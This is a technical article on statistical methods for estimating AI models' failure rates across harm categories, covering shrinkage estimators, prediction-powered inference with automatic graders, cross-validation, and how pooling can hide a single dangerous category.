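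Other recent safety studies use related models but don't shrink rates across harm categories. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates refusal rates for 100 harmful prompts, using a prior that favours rates near 0% or 100%. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) pools across participants and prompts in its analysis of successful attacks but estimates a separate effect for each type of scenario.

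Papers still commonly report raw rates for tiny categories. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often attacks succeeded against seven language models in each harm category, and cautions that many subcategories contain only one to five harmful behaviours. Its physical harm category contains 14 behaviours, and the success rate there ranges from 0.1% to 14.3% across models. A rate as low as 0.1% is possible only if each behaviour was attempted many times, and repeated attempts at the same behaviour are not independent.

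The 14% to 19% reduction in error found on benchmarks may not carry over to data in which failures are rare. Fogliato and colleagues calculated each category's sampling variance from its own measured accuracy, which fails when every answer in the category is correct. With a true failure rate of 4%, that would happen in 66% of categories with ten items and 13% of those with 50. An evaluator who applies this estimator to rare failures should therefore use a pooled or predicted sampling variance.

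## Adding automatic graders, category trees and validation

When human-graded responses are scarce, evaluators can supplement shrinkage with grades from a program, which can cheaply grade every response. They can also use category groupings, since harm categories often belong to broader groups whose members behave alike. In September 2026, Kawano and colleagues built both into a Fay–Herriot model and added a way to check the estimates without knowing the true rates. They tested the method on two data sets in which every outcome was known.

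### Correcting an automatic grader

Suppose a model produces 1,000 responses in one harm category, and an automatic grader, usually another language model, flags 7% of them as failures. People then grade a random 100 of these responses and find five failures. The automatic grader flagged nine of the same 100, so its failure rate on that sample was four percentage points too high. Subtracting four points from 7% gives a corrected failure rate of 3%.

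This method, which dates from 2023, is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). In symbols, the corrected rate is

F_i + (y_i − f_i),

where F_i is the share of all responses that the automatic grader flags, f_i is the share it flags in the human-graded sample, and y_i is the direct estimate from the human grades. Over repeated random samples, the corrected rate is right on average however bad the automatic grader is.

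The same formula can be written as y_i + (F_i − f_i). The sample contained more flagged responses than the category as a whole, 9% against 7%, so it probably contained too many failures as well. PPI lowers the direct estimate of 5% by the full two points. If the grader is unreliable, that is too much, and a tuned version called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a slope λ:

y_i + λ(F_i − f_i).

The best λ is the covariance between the human and automatic grades divided by the variance of the automatic grades. If the grader's nine flags included all five failures, λ is 0.56 and the tuned estimate is 3.9%. Its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for plain PPI and 2.1 for the direct estimate.

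With the best λ, the variance is V_i(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the human and automatic grades. If ρ is zero, the best λ is also zero and the direct estimate is unchanged. Plain PPI can have a higher variance than the direct estimate. If the human and automatic grades have equal variance, plain PPI improves on the direct estimate only when ρ is above 0.5.

Survey statisticians have used both formulas for decades. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that PPI is identical to an estimator from 1976. PPI++ is the generalised regression estimator (GREG), which fits a regression of the expensive measurement on the cheap one, predicts the outcome for every item, and adds the average prediction error in the sample to the average prediction. With a single cheap measurement, GREG reduces to the formula with λ, because the best λ is the regression slope. *Demystifying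 Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes the same connection.

Mozer also explains why the correction y_i − f_i has to come from the category itself. If an evaluator applies one average correction to two groups, the correction cancels when the groups are compared, and any difference between them in the grader's mistakes remains. More human grades don't reduce this bias. In the earlier example of a grader that wrongly flagged 2% of acceptable responses in half of the categories, a shared correction would leave the false differences in place, while separate corrections would remove them on average. However, each separate correction would use only that category's human grades.

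### Smoothing the corrected rates

A correction based on a few dozen human grades is still noisy, so Kawano and colleagues use the tuned estimates, instead of the direct ones, as the input to a Fay–Herriot model. They call this prediction-powered smoothing.

Automatic grades can reduce the sampling variance V_i within a category, and their category averages can serve as a covariate across categories. A grader can work well for one use and poorly for the other. A grader that always scores five points too high would still be an excellent covariate, because the regression would absorb the five points.

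The second extension uses a tree of categories. Fraud and illegal substances might both belong to a broader group called crime, for example. With two levels, the model for the true rate becomes

theta_i = x_i'beta + g_k + u_i,

where g_k is an effect shared by every category in group k and u_i is the category's own deviation. Each level has its own variance, A_1 for the groups and A_2 for the categories within them. Two categories in the same group then have deviations from the regression with a correlation of A_1/(A_1 + A_2). If fraud turns out worse than predicted, the model raises its estimate for illegal substances more than its estimate for a category in another group.

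With a category tree, if only A_2 were zero, each category would get its group's value instead of all categories getting the same value. But an evaluation with eight categories might have only three groups, which would provide very little evidence about A_1.

Kawano and colleagues average over possible values of each variance instead of using a single estimate, so no variance is exactly zero. Without a tree, they use the flat prior on A, which gave the direct estimates for the eight hypothetical categories an average weight of 0.47. With a tree, they rescale the estimates to have a standard deviation of 1 and give each level's variance an inverse gamma prior with shape 3 and scale 0.6. The rescaling removes the dependence on units that made the earlier inverse gamma example erratic. However, the prior gives almost no probability to variances below 0.05 on that scale, so it favors differences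 between categories. In a model with one level, it would give the direct estimates for the eight categories a weight of 0.19.

### Accuracy on 34 task types

The first test used 9,324 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of benchmark results. The categories were 34 task types from five benchmarks, and the aim was to estimate the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on each. Kawano and colleagues randomly sampled 10% of the questions in each task type, about 27 per type, and repeated this 100 times.

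They tried three kinds of easily obtained information about each question. The first two were the answers of two older models, one specialised in mathematics and the other a small general model. Whether these models answered correctly had correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, respectively, with whether phi-4 did. The third, which they call historical difficulty, was the share of roughly 2,200 earlier models that had answered the question correctly, and it had a correlation of 0.61 with phi-4's correctness.

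The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error), in percentage points, as the parts of the method are added one at a time.

| Method | Mathematics model | General model | Historical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Fay–Herriot, no covariates | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Same, with tuned estimates as input | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Same, with the category average as covariate | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
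| Same, with the tree | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Pooling without covariates reduced the typical error only from 8.2 to 8.0 points, or the squared error by about 4%. The full method with historical difficulty reduced the squared error by 47%, which made it almost as accurate as direct estimates from twice as many questions. An ordinary Fay–Herriot model that used historical difficulty only as a covariate had a typical error of 6.7 points, so the covariate alone accounted for much of the improvement.

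Plain pooling probably helped so little because phi-4's accuracy varies widely between task types, so the Fay-Herriot model barely changes the direct estimates. Failure rates on a safety test may be closer together, as in the hypothetical categories with A = 4, where plain pooling cut the squared error by about 30%.

A correlation measured on single questions is a poor guide to a covariate's value. The two older models had nearly equal correlations, but the general model's averages were far more useful. The mathematics model's averages were misleading because it did well on mathematics tasks and badly on following instructions. The tree corrected part of this because the errors were similar within each benchmark.

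Plain PPI increased the typical error to 10.6 points with the mathematics model and 10.5 with the general one. Tuning reduced the slope to about a third and brought the error back to that of the direct estimates or slightly below. Coverage of the intervals was between 93% and 95% for all the methods.

A safety evaluator who reuses a set of prompts can use earlier models' results as something like a measure of each prompt's historical difficulty. But the evaluator might have results from five earlier models, not 2,200, and a prompt on which none of the five failed could still be hard for the next one.

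### User satisfaction in 63 categories

The second test treated PRISM, the collection of rated conversations, as the traffic of one deployed service. PRISM contains 68,371 responses that users rated from 1 to 100. Each of the 63 categories combined one of 21 language models with one of three types of conversation. A 10% sample gave about 108 ratings per category.

The automatic grader, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5 nano, predicted each user's rating from the conversation. Grading everything cost about six dollars. The grader's predictions correlated at only 0.40 with individual ratings but at 0.93 with category averages. Kawano and colleagues also tried adding three details of each response: its length, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the user chose it over the alternatives.

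| Method | Typical error, grader only | Typical error, grader and response details |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned estimates | 2.42 | 2.15 |
| Smoothed | 2.25 | 1.53 |
| Smoothed with the tree | 1.94 | 1.72 |

The direct estimates had a typical error of 2.51 points. The category tree improved the estimates when the grader was the only extra information, but made them worse once the model included the response details. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a sensible tree will help.

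In the quarter of categories with the least precise direct estimates, 95% intervals averaged 15 points wide for the direct estimates, 12 for the tuned estimates and 7 for the best smoothed estimates. Over repeated samples, the best smoothed method's intervals contained the true value 94% of the time, so they weren't narrower simply because they were overconfident. These categories also had the lowest satisfaction, so they are where a monitor would most want precision.

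The size of the gain depends on unusually good information. One of the three details was whether the user chose the response, which was close to a second rating by the same person. Users gave the responses they chose an average rating of 82 and the others 54, while the automatic grader's scores for the two groups differed by only about five points. Kawano and colleagues added all three details at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A safety evaluator will rarely have anything as informative as the user's choice.

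### Shrinking toward the grader, or recalibrating it

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, don't use a regression. They tune PPI separately in each category, then shrink the result toward F_i, the grader's average for that category. The weight on the tuned estimate is ω/(ω + V_i), where V_i is now that estimate's sampling variance. ω takes the place of A, and they choose it to minimise an estimate of the total squared error.

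They tested the method on average star ratings for 200 Amazon products, with a weak and a strong language model as graders, and on the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups of galaxy images. The table shows the mean squared error in thousandths.

| Method | Amazon, weak grader | Amazon, strong grader | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Grader's averages, uncorrected | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
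| Tuned PPI | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| Tuned PPI, shrunk | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

The shrunken estimates were the most accurate in all three cases, even though the uncorrected averages ranged from very good to much worse than the direct estimates. The method is guaranteed to choose a good ω only as the number of categories grows. Li and Ignatiadis give no intervals.

This estimator has a similar problem when ω is zero. With equal sampling variances and a very large set of automatic grades, this happens whenever the average squared gap between the tuned estimates and the grader's averages is no larger than the sampling variance. Each category then gets the automatic grader's uncorrected rate, and the human grades have no effect on the reported rates. With eight categories, ω would be zero about 14% of the time even if the variance of the grader's errors across categories were as large as the sampling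 variance.

A more cautious approach uses other categories to improve the automatic grader, not to adjust the failure rates directly. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, learn from all the other categories how automatic scores relate to human ones, use that relationship to convert the automatic scores, and then apply PPI within the category. The final correction uses only that category's human grades, so if the category is unlike the others, its estimate is less precise but not biased.

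They prove that in large samples this can improve on tuned PPI only if the relationship between human and automatic scores is curved. A straight-line conversion doesn't change the correlation, which determines the variance. The method therefore can't help when a grader outputs only pass or fail, since a straight line fits any relationship with two possible scores. An evaluator who wants to share a grader across harm categories in this way should have it score on a finer scale.

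In their main study, Emmenegger and colleagues tested whether language models answer election questions differently when told a user's race or party. The study had 72 categories of 186 response pairs each, and people rated 40 pairs per category for similarity of meaning. Using a conversion learned from other categories narrowed the intervals. Since the true averages were unknown, they checked accuracy in a separate test that used one language model's scores as the truth and another's as the automatic grades. In that test, estimating λ within each category made the intervals too narrow in small samples, so they fixed λ at 1 for the human data. Kawano and colleagues avoided most of this problem by estimating one slope from all categories together. Coverage for their tuned estimates was 94% with 27 labels per category.

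### Checking estimates without the truth

An evaluator with one sample doesn't know which of these methods worked best on it, so the usual check is cross-validation. With five folds, the evaluator randomly splits each category's graded items into five parts, computes the estimates from four parts, compares them with the direct estimates from the fifth, and repeats this for each part. The naive score is the average squared difference between the two sets of estimates.

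That naive score greatly overstates the error because the held-out rates are very noisy. With 100 prompts per category and a 4% failure rate, each held-out part has 20 prompts and a sampling variance of 19.2 squared percentage points. A direct estimate from the other 80 prompts has a true squared error of 4.8 on average, but its naive score averages 24. The extra 19.2 is nearly the same for every method, so the naive score can still rank methods well.

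In *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, Dong and Li (2026) correct the cross-validation score for household surveys by subtracting the variance of the held-out estimates across folds and adding twice their covariance with the fitted estimates. All the folds come from the same sample, so comparing them can't reveal the error they share, and the correction leaves it in. If the sample happens to contain too few failures, every held-out rate will tend to be too low, and the adjusted score will favour methods that follow the sample closely.

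Dong and Li put an upper limit on this remaining bias and call a comparison inconclusive when two scores differ by less than the limit. Kawano and colleagues estimate the bias instead. For each category it is

V_i − 2·Cov(y_i, estimate),

where the covariance measures how strongly the final estimate follows the direct one. They subtract this from the adjusted score to get a debiased score. For direct estimates the covariance is V_i, so the adjusted score is too low by V_i. For an estimate that ignores the category's own data the covariance is zero, and the adjusted score is too high by V_i.

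Several procedures, each with the same total number of ratings, were used to choose among seven estimators on PRISM. Two of them split the ratings into separate samples for fitting and checking.

| Procedure | Typical error of the chosen estimator | Reported error divided by true error |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Naive cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
| Separate samples, half and half | 1.56 | 2.59 |
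| Separate samples, 80% and 20% | 1.68 | 3.54 |

The debiasing gave a realistic error to report, but it didn't improve the choice of estimator, since naive cross-validation chose equally well. A debiased score from a single sample can still be far off. In the one sample that Kawano and colleagues work through in detail, the chosen estimator's debiased score was 1.09, while its typical error over repeated samples was 1.53. Dong and Li's limit was so cautious on these data that every comparison was inconclusive.

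### Judging a fit that pools completely

Dong and Li tested whether their score can detect excessive pooling. They simulated 50 surveys of women's literacy in Zambia's ten provinces and included a model whose prior allowed almost no differences between provinces. Their score rejected that model in all 50 surveys, by a margin larger than the limit on the bias.

The common shortcut of leaving out one whole province at a time favored the overpooled model in all 50. That check measures how well a model predicts a province with no data. Removing a province's data hardly changes a heavily pooled estimate but deprives a good estimate of its most useful information. Leaving out whole categories is therefore a poor way to test whether a zero estimate of A has caused too much pooling.

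The simulated surveys covered 1,500 households in each province, so the differences between provinces stood out from the noise. The eight hypothetical categories are a much harder case. The next table shows five-fold scores, in squared percentage points, for three ways to estimate their rates, using the pooled sampling variance. The last two columns give the true average error each method would have with four fifths of the prompts.

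| Estimate | Adjusted score | Debiased score | Expected error if A = 0 | Expected error if A = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Half direct, half pooled | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Direct | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The adjusted score slightly favours the direct estimates, but the debiased score strongly favours pooling. Dong and Li's limit on the bias would be 11.5 for the pooled mean and the direct estimates. This is far more than the difference between the adjusted scores, so Dong and Li would call the comparison inconclusive.

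The debiased scores nearly match the errors expected if A were zero, but this doesn't confirm the zero estimate. Without covariates, the score for the pooled mean depends on the data mainly through S, the same sum of squared deviations that made the REML estimate zero. If A were 4, that score would have a standard error of 3.7 across repeated evaluations, so a value of 0.5 would not be surprising. Cross-validation reuses the eight measured rates, so it adds no information about their spread.

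The score becomes more useful with more categories. With 100, the standard error would fall to 1.1. Evaluators can also use the score to compare a regression prediction with a pooled mean or a tree, which they can't do with a single estimate of A. They can also give some categories more weight in the total, such as the most dangerous ones.

Scores for single categories can also show where a model has pooled too much. In the real Zambian survey, Dong and Li's comparison of two reasonable models was inconclusive overall, but it favoured the model that shrank less in Lusaka and Copperbelt, the two provinces with the highest literacy. These scores are useful only for categories with plenty of data. With 100 prompts, the debiased score for the pooled mean would range from −2.8 for a category measured at 4% to 6.2 for the one measured at 1%, even though a squared error cannot be negative. For a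 category measured at 8% on 1,000 prompts, the score would be about 15 for a pooled rate of 4% and 0.9 for the direct estimate, a clear reason not to pool that category.

### Rare failures remain untested

Kawano and colleagues measured accuracy and satisfaction, which vary a great deal from item to item. They suggest that smoothing may help even more with rare outcomes, but neither of their tests included one.

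Their benchmark analysis left out any task type whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, because its estimated variance was zero. On average, this excluded fewer than one of the 34 types per sample. If the true failure rate were 4%, a category with 27 labels would have no failures 33% of the time, so the same rule would discard about a third of such categories.

Automatic grades don't necessarily solve this. Suppose people find no failures in a sample of 100 responses, the automatic grader flags 4% of that sample and 3% of all responses, and λ, estimated from the other categories, is 0.56. The tuned estimate is then −0.6%, which is impossible for a failure rate but can still be entered into the normal model as a measurement.

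Very rare failures cause a different problem. Dobi and colleagues describe a case where 0.1% of items are violations and the grader wrongly flags another 0.1%. If the grader also catches every violation, a random sample of 100 items has an 82% chance of containing no flagged items. The correction estimated from such a sample is zero, so plain PPI reports a rate of 0.2%, twice the true rate, with a standard error of zero.

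Choosing more of the flagged items for human review would help, and both PPI and GREG can allow for unequal chances of selection. Kawano and colleagues sampled items with equal probability within each category, so their results don't show how well smoothing would work when those probabilities differ.

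## When pooling hides a dangerous category

Shrinkage lowers the average error over all categories, but an evaluator deciding whether a system is safe to release may care more about the worst category. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, write that researchers who use shrinkage "prioritize favorable group performance over protecting individual performance". Fogliato and colleagues made the same choice when they judged estimators by their mean squared error averaged over all subgroups. That average can be low even when one category is badly underestimated.

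### One bad category among thirty

Suppose an evaluation has 30 harm categories with 50 independent prompts each. The true failure rate is 2% in 29 categories and 10% in the other, and the developer has promised not to release a model that fails more than 5% of the time in any category.

The mean true rate is 2.3%, the between-category variance A is about 2.1, and the sampling variance at the pooled rate is about 4.4. Each direct estimate therefore gets a weight of about a third. The bad category has five failures on average, a measured rate of 10%, which shrinkage lowers to 4.8%, below the limit.

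Using more accurate sampling variances makes the problem worse. At a true rate of 10%, the sampling variance is 18, so the direct estimate's weight falls to 0.11 and the reported rate falls to 3.1%. If the estimate of A is zero, which would happen in roughly a fifth of such evaluations, the reported rate is 2.3%.

The next table compares five ways to report the rates, using the pooled sampling variance and the true values of A and the mean. A false alarm is a category with a true rate of 2% and a reported rate above 5%. The capped and stretched estimates are two of the protections discussed below.

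| Method | Reported rate after five failures | Chance that the bad category exceeds 5% | Expected false alarms | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 10.0% | 89% | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Fay–Herriot | 4.8% | 38% | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| Fay–Herriot, capped | 7.9% | 75% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Fay–Herriot, stretched | 6.7% | 75% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Pooled rate | 2.3% | 0% | 0 | 2.1 |

Shrinkage cuts the average squared error by about two thirds, but it raises the squared error for the dangerous category from 18 to 29. In most evaluations, the shrunken estimates fail to flag that category. The direct estimates usually flag it, but they also wrongly flag two or three safe categories per evaluation. If a false alarm only means running a few hundred more prompts and a miss means releasing a dangerous model, the direct estimates are the better guide here.

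### When categories can share a distribution

The Fay–Herriot model treats the categories as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance sets one apart. In the example, this assumption makes a measured rate of 10% look mostly like bad luck.

Some features of AI systems support the assumption that failure rates are similar across categories. The same training may teach a model to refuse many kinds of request, and one filter may screen all of them. If that filter breaks, failure rates will probably rise in every category. Using a single grader with the same standard also makes the rates more alike, but the grader may make similar mistakes across categories.

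Pooling is also harder to justify because a developer may train the model specifically on some harms and barely consider others. The weakness on illegal substances in Anthropic's tests, for example, may not exist in other categories. Developers usually work hardest on the most severe harms, so those categories may have lower failure rates than the rest. Shrinkage would then raise their estimates. But if the safeguards for one severe harm fail, shrinkage would lower that category's estimate, where an error would do the most harm.

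Attackers create a different problem because they can choose which category to attack. If they can find the weakest one, the highest true failure rate matters more than the average. Attackers also change their prompts until something works, so a rate measured on fixed prompts may be far below the rate they achieve.

An evaluator can rarely tell from the results alone whether the categories are exchangeable. Zarei, Arima and Jona Lasinio (2021), in *A new robust Bayesian small area estimation via α‐stable model*, cite earlier work showing that violations of the model's assumptions about the true rates are hard to detect unless the sampling variance is small compared with the variance of the true rates. With 50 prompts per category and rare failures, the sampling variance is usually too large, so the evaluator has to justify pooling with knowledge of how the system works.

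### Why flagged items don't belong in the average

Developers often have more data on a dangerous category than the random test prompts provide. Users report bad responses, filters flag conversations, and red teams (people hired to attack the system) write prompts to make it fail. Adding these items to a small random sample changes what the failure rate measures.

Kawano and colleagues show how little selection it takes to distort an average. In their biased sample of PRISM conversations, the correlation between a response's rating and its being sampled was only about 0.03 when they sampled 5% of the data. The bias of an unweighted average is

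r · s · √((1 − f)/f),

where r is that correlation, s is the standard deviation of the ratings and f is the share of items sampled. Here it comes to about an eighth of a standard deviation. That is as large as the standard error of an average of about 60 random ratings, although the biased sample contained roughly 3,400.

Prediction-powered inference doesn't fix this, because a biased sample of human-graded items biases its correction too. Kawano and colleagues also point out that the graded data alone can't show whether a model of the selection process is right.

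The effect on failure rates can be much larger. Suppose a category with a true rate of 2% has one failure in 50 random prompts, and the evaluator adds 50 red-team prompts, ten of which cause failures. The measured rate is then 11%. The sample also appears twice as large, which halves the sampling variance, so the model gives this misleading rate a weight of about 1/2 instead of 1/3. The reported rate becomes 6.5%, which is above the limit. The inflated 11% rate also raises the mean toward which the model shrinks the other categories.

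Red-team failures prove that a weakness exists, even if random prompts would seldom reveal it, and the evaluator should report them separately. The evaluator can also use the red-team success rate as a covariate in the regression, since a covariate doesn't have to be an unbiased measure of the failure rate. If the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection, as Pinterest does, weighting can remove the selection bias.

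### Limiting the pull on an outlier

The simplest protection is to pool only categories of similar severity, or ones that rely on the same safeguard. Suppose the bad category belongs to a group of five severe harms, and the other four have true rates of 2%. The group's mean is 3.6% and its A is 12.8, so the direct estimate gets a weight of 0.65 and the bad category's reported rate is 7.7%.

A group of only five categories provides very little information about the between-category variance A, and the estimate of A will often be zero. Evaluators must choose the groups before seeing the results, because otherwise they could group the bad category with whichever ones make it look best. A category tree is a compromise, since it shares some information between groups. For the few harms where a single failure would be catastrophic, evaluators may prefer to pay for more prompts instead of pooling.

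Efron and Morris proposed another protection, called limited translation. The evaluator shrinks each rate as usual but never moves it by more than a fixed amount, such as one standard error. In the example, one standard error at the pooled rate is 2.1 points, so the measured 10% can fall only to 7.9%.

In the example, the cap lowers the bad category's squared error from 29 to 20 but raises each safe category's from 0.4 to 0.8, because the model can no longer fully correct an unlucky result there. These changes almost cancel in the average. If all 30 categories had a true rate of 2%, the cap would provide no benefit and would nearly double the error. The cap also limits the damage from a zero estimate of A, because it still keeps each category's reported rate within one standard error of its own result.

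A third approach changes the distribution assumed for the true rates. The usual normal distribution makes large deviations very unlikely. A heavy-tailed distribution allows occasional large deviations, so the model shrinks a rate far from the others less.

For example, suppose the evaluator knew that one category in 30 has a true failure rate of 10% and the rest have 2%, but didn't know which one. The table shows the estimates for a category with 50 prompts.

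| Failures | Measured rate | Fay–Herriot | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 8% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 10% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 12% | 5.4% | 9.4% |

The mixture treats three failures as bad luck and six as strong evidence of a real problem. The "spike-and-slab" mixture model in *Small Area Estimation With Uncertain Random Effects* works the same way.

Zarei and colleagues review several other models that allow for outliers. One uses a t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Another gives outlying areas a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are heavier still, but the analyst must already know which areas are outliers. Their own model uses a family of distributions that includes both the normal and the Cauchy, and it estimates from the data how heavy the tails are. In effect, each area gets its own between-area variance, which is a common factor multiplied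 by one specific to that area. They developed it to estimate the share of students who pass all six parts of a fitness test in each of 57 California counties, some of which are outliers.

These models need many categories because outliers are rare. If one of 30 categories is bad, the evaluator has only one example for estimating how common such categories are and how far they deviate. With eight categories, those estimates would depend almost entirely on the prior.

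### Exceeding a limit and ranking

A category's true failure rate can have a substantial chance of exceeding 5% even when its estimate is below 5%. When the bad category has five failures, the Fay–Herriot model gives its true rate a mean of 4.8% and a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the probability that the rate exceeds 5% is 43%. For a category with one failure, the probability is about 1%. Reporting these probabilities would show a danger that readers could miss from the estimates alone.

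The evaluator can then decide how large a probability justifies action. If missing a dangerous category is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act whenever the probability is above 10%. In the example, three failures are just enough to push it above 10%. This rule flags the same categories as comparing direct estimates with the 5% limit, so the evaluator can use shrinkage and still catch the bad category 89% of the time.

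These probabilities depend on the model being right, and a zero estimate of A makes them unreliable. Suppose the limit is 6% in the earlier evaluation of eight categories with 100 prompts each. With A fixed at zero, a category with six failures has about a 0.2% chance that its true failure rate exceeds the limit. Averaging over A with a flat prior raises that chance to roughly 24%. An evaluator who reports these probabilities should therefore always average over A.

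A good response to a warning is to test the suspicious category again. Five failures in 50 prompts are weak evidence that the true rate exceeds 5%, since a category with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce five or more failures about 10% of the time. With 200 new prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect a true rate of 10% about 86% of the time. The evaluator should analyse the new prompts separately from the original ones, because a category chosen for its high failure count probably failed more often in the original test than its true rate would predict.

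Rankings need yet another treatment, because shrunken estimates are closer together than the true rates and so understate the gap between the best and worst categories. In 1984, Thomas Louis proposed stretching the estimates until their spread matches the estimated spread of the true rates. When the sampling variances are equal, this means using the square root of the usual weight on the direct estimate. In the example, the weight rises from 0.33 to 0.57 and the bad category's estimated rate rises from 4.8% to 6.7%. The average squared error also rises, from 1.4 to 1.8. If A is estimated as zero, all the estimates are the same and stretching cannot separate them.

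Shrinking or stretching the estimates doesn't change the order of categories with equal numbers of prompts, and that order is unreliable. Although the bad category's true failure rate is five times as high as the others', it would have more failures than every other category in only about two thirds of evaluations.

### Intervals that are right on average

When there are many categories, a 95% interval may contain the true rate 95% of the time in each category, or only on average across all of them. The ordinary shrinkage interval is designed to achieve 95% on average. It does so in the example, but the interval for the dangerous category never contains the true rate.

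That interval is the shrunken estimate plus or minus 2.4 points. It contains the true rate more than 99% of the time in each of the 29 safe categories and about 2% of the time in the bad one. Coverage averages 96% across all 30 categories, so checking only the average would not reveal the problem.

Even average coverage isn't guaranteed, because it depends on the true rates being normally distributed. Armstrong and colleagues show that nominal 95% intervals can average only 74% coverage when the true rates follow an unfavourable distribution. The risk grows with shrinkage. Their rule of thumb is that average coverage falls short by less than five percentage points when the direct estimate has a weight of at least 0.3.

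Their remedy, which Fogliato and colleagues used on AI benchmarks, keeps the shrunken estimate but widens the interval. The half-width is

c · (1 − B_i) · √V_i,

where c is large enough to give 95% average coverage under the worst possible distribution of true rates with variance A. In the example, c is 4.9 and the interval is plus or minus 3.4 points, compared with 4.1 for the direct estimate. The wider interval still contains the bad category's true rate only 12% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues are open about this. They find that their intervals fall short for roughly the same categories whose estimates shrinkage makes worse, those with true rates far from their predictions.

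In simulations with 100 to 500 units and normally distributed errors, the average coverage of the robust intervals was never below about 92%, while that of the ordinary intervals fell as low as 79%. Armstrong and colleagues also applied the method to estimates of how growing up in each of 595 US commuting zones affects children's later income. For children from poorer families, the 90% robust intervals averaged plus or minus $160 a year, compared with $643 without shrinkage.

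The method also deals with zero estimates of A by setting a lower limit on A, which Armstrong and colleagues derive from an approximate Bayesian calculation with a flat prior. With m categories, equal sampling variances and equal weights, the limit is 2V/m. The direct estimate therefore gets a weight of at least 2/(m + 2), which is 0.20 with eight categories and 0.06 with 30.

For the original eight categories, the lower limit on A is 0.96. The category with one failure gets a rate of 3.4% and those with six get 4.4%, each plus or minus 2.8 points, compared with plus or minus 1.4 points for the naive interval after a zero estimate. The method raises any estimate of A below 0.96 to 0.96, so a small change in the counts can't cause a jump like the one under the MIX rule. But its average coverage with eight categories is uncertain, because the theory behind the coverage assumes many categories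 and a true A above zero, and the simulations had at least 100 units.

Intervals with the right average coverage over all categories may not have it over those with the highest measured rates, so evaluators who examine only the worst categories can't rely on that average. Armstrong and colleagues derive wider intervals for such a selected group, but calculating them requires a smooth estimate of the distribution of measured rates, which again requires many categories. A simpler precaution is to include severity as a covariate. Under Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions, the intervals then have the right average coverage at each level of severity, so good coverage for mild harms can't make up for poor coverage for severe ones.

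### Intervals that hold for each category

*Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage* (Yu and Hoff, 2016) describes intervals that use the other categories' data and still keep 95% coverage in each category. An interval consists of all the candidate rates that a test at the 5% level doesn't reject. The usual test rejects a candidate rate if the measured rate would be in the highest or lowest 2.5% of results if that candidate were true. Any other split of the 5% between the two sides would give the same coverage, and Yu and Hoff choose the split that makes the intervals shortest on average, given the rates in the other categories.

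If a candidate rate is well above the others' average, their test uses nearly all of its 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the candidate on measured rates that are too far below it, and it does the reverse if the candidate is well below the average. When a category's measured rate equals the average, the interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so it is 16% shorter. Armstrong and colleagues note that when the sampling variances are known, no method with 95% coverage for every category can shorten the expected interval by more than about 15%. Shrinkage can achieve large gains only because it gives up that guarantee.

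Gains can be larger when the variances are unknown and samples are tiny. Yu and Hoff used radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties, some with only one or two homes. The standard intervals were on average 30% wider than Yu and Hoff's. In simulations with known county averages, ordinary shrinkage intervals contained the true average between 91% and 98% of the time, depending on the county. Yu and Hoff's intervals were about as wide on average as the shrinkage intervals, and are designed to have 95% coverage in every county if the measurements within each county are normally distributed. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018) extends the approach to the Fay–Herriot setting with covariates.

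These intervals remain valid when the estimate of A is zero, because the other categories' data affect only the interval's shape. For a category with six failures in 100, the interval is 2.8% to 9.2%. The textbook direct interval is 2.2% to 9.8%, and the naive pooled one is 2.6% to 5.4%.

However, Yu and Hoff's intervals can be very wide for an outlier. Suppose the bad category among the 30 had 500 prompts and 50 failures. The direct interval would be 7.4% to 12.6%, clearly above the 5% limit. If the other 29 categories averaged 2% and gave a zero estimate of A, Yu and Hoff's interval would be 2.0% to 12.2%. It would still have its stated coverage, but it could no longer show that the category is dangerous.

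Significance tests that borrow information have the same weakness. *Smaller p-values via indirect information* (Hoff, 2019) constructs p-values that can be as small as half the usual p-value when a result agrees with the other groups. The false positive rate stays correct even if the model linking the groups is wrong. But when the result disagrees with the other groups, the p-value can exceed the usual one by any factor. If a category has five failures in 50 trials and the limit is 5%, the ordinary two-sided p-value is about 0.10, while Hoff's would be about 0.95 if the other categories are well below the limit. To test whether one category is worse than the limit, an evaluator should use only that category's data.

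Yu and Hoff's theory assumes normally distributed results, which is a poor approximation when there are only a few failures in 50 prompts. Lei and Si adapt the approach to proportions, including a version based on the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval itself uses no data from other categories. For five failures in 50, it runs from 4.3% to 21.4%, which is wide but shows that the true rate could be far above 5%.

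### Intervals without a variance estimate

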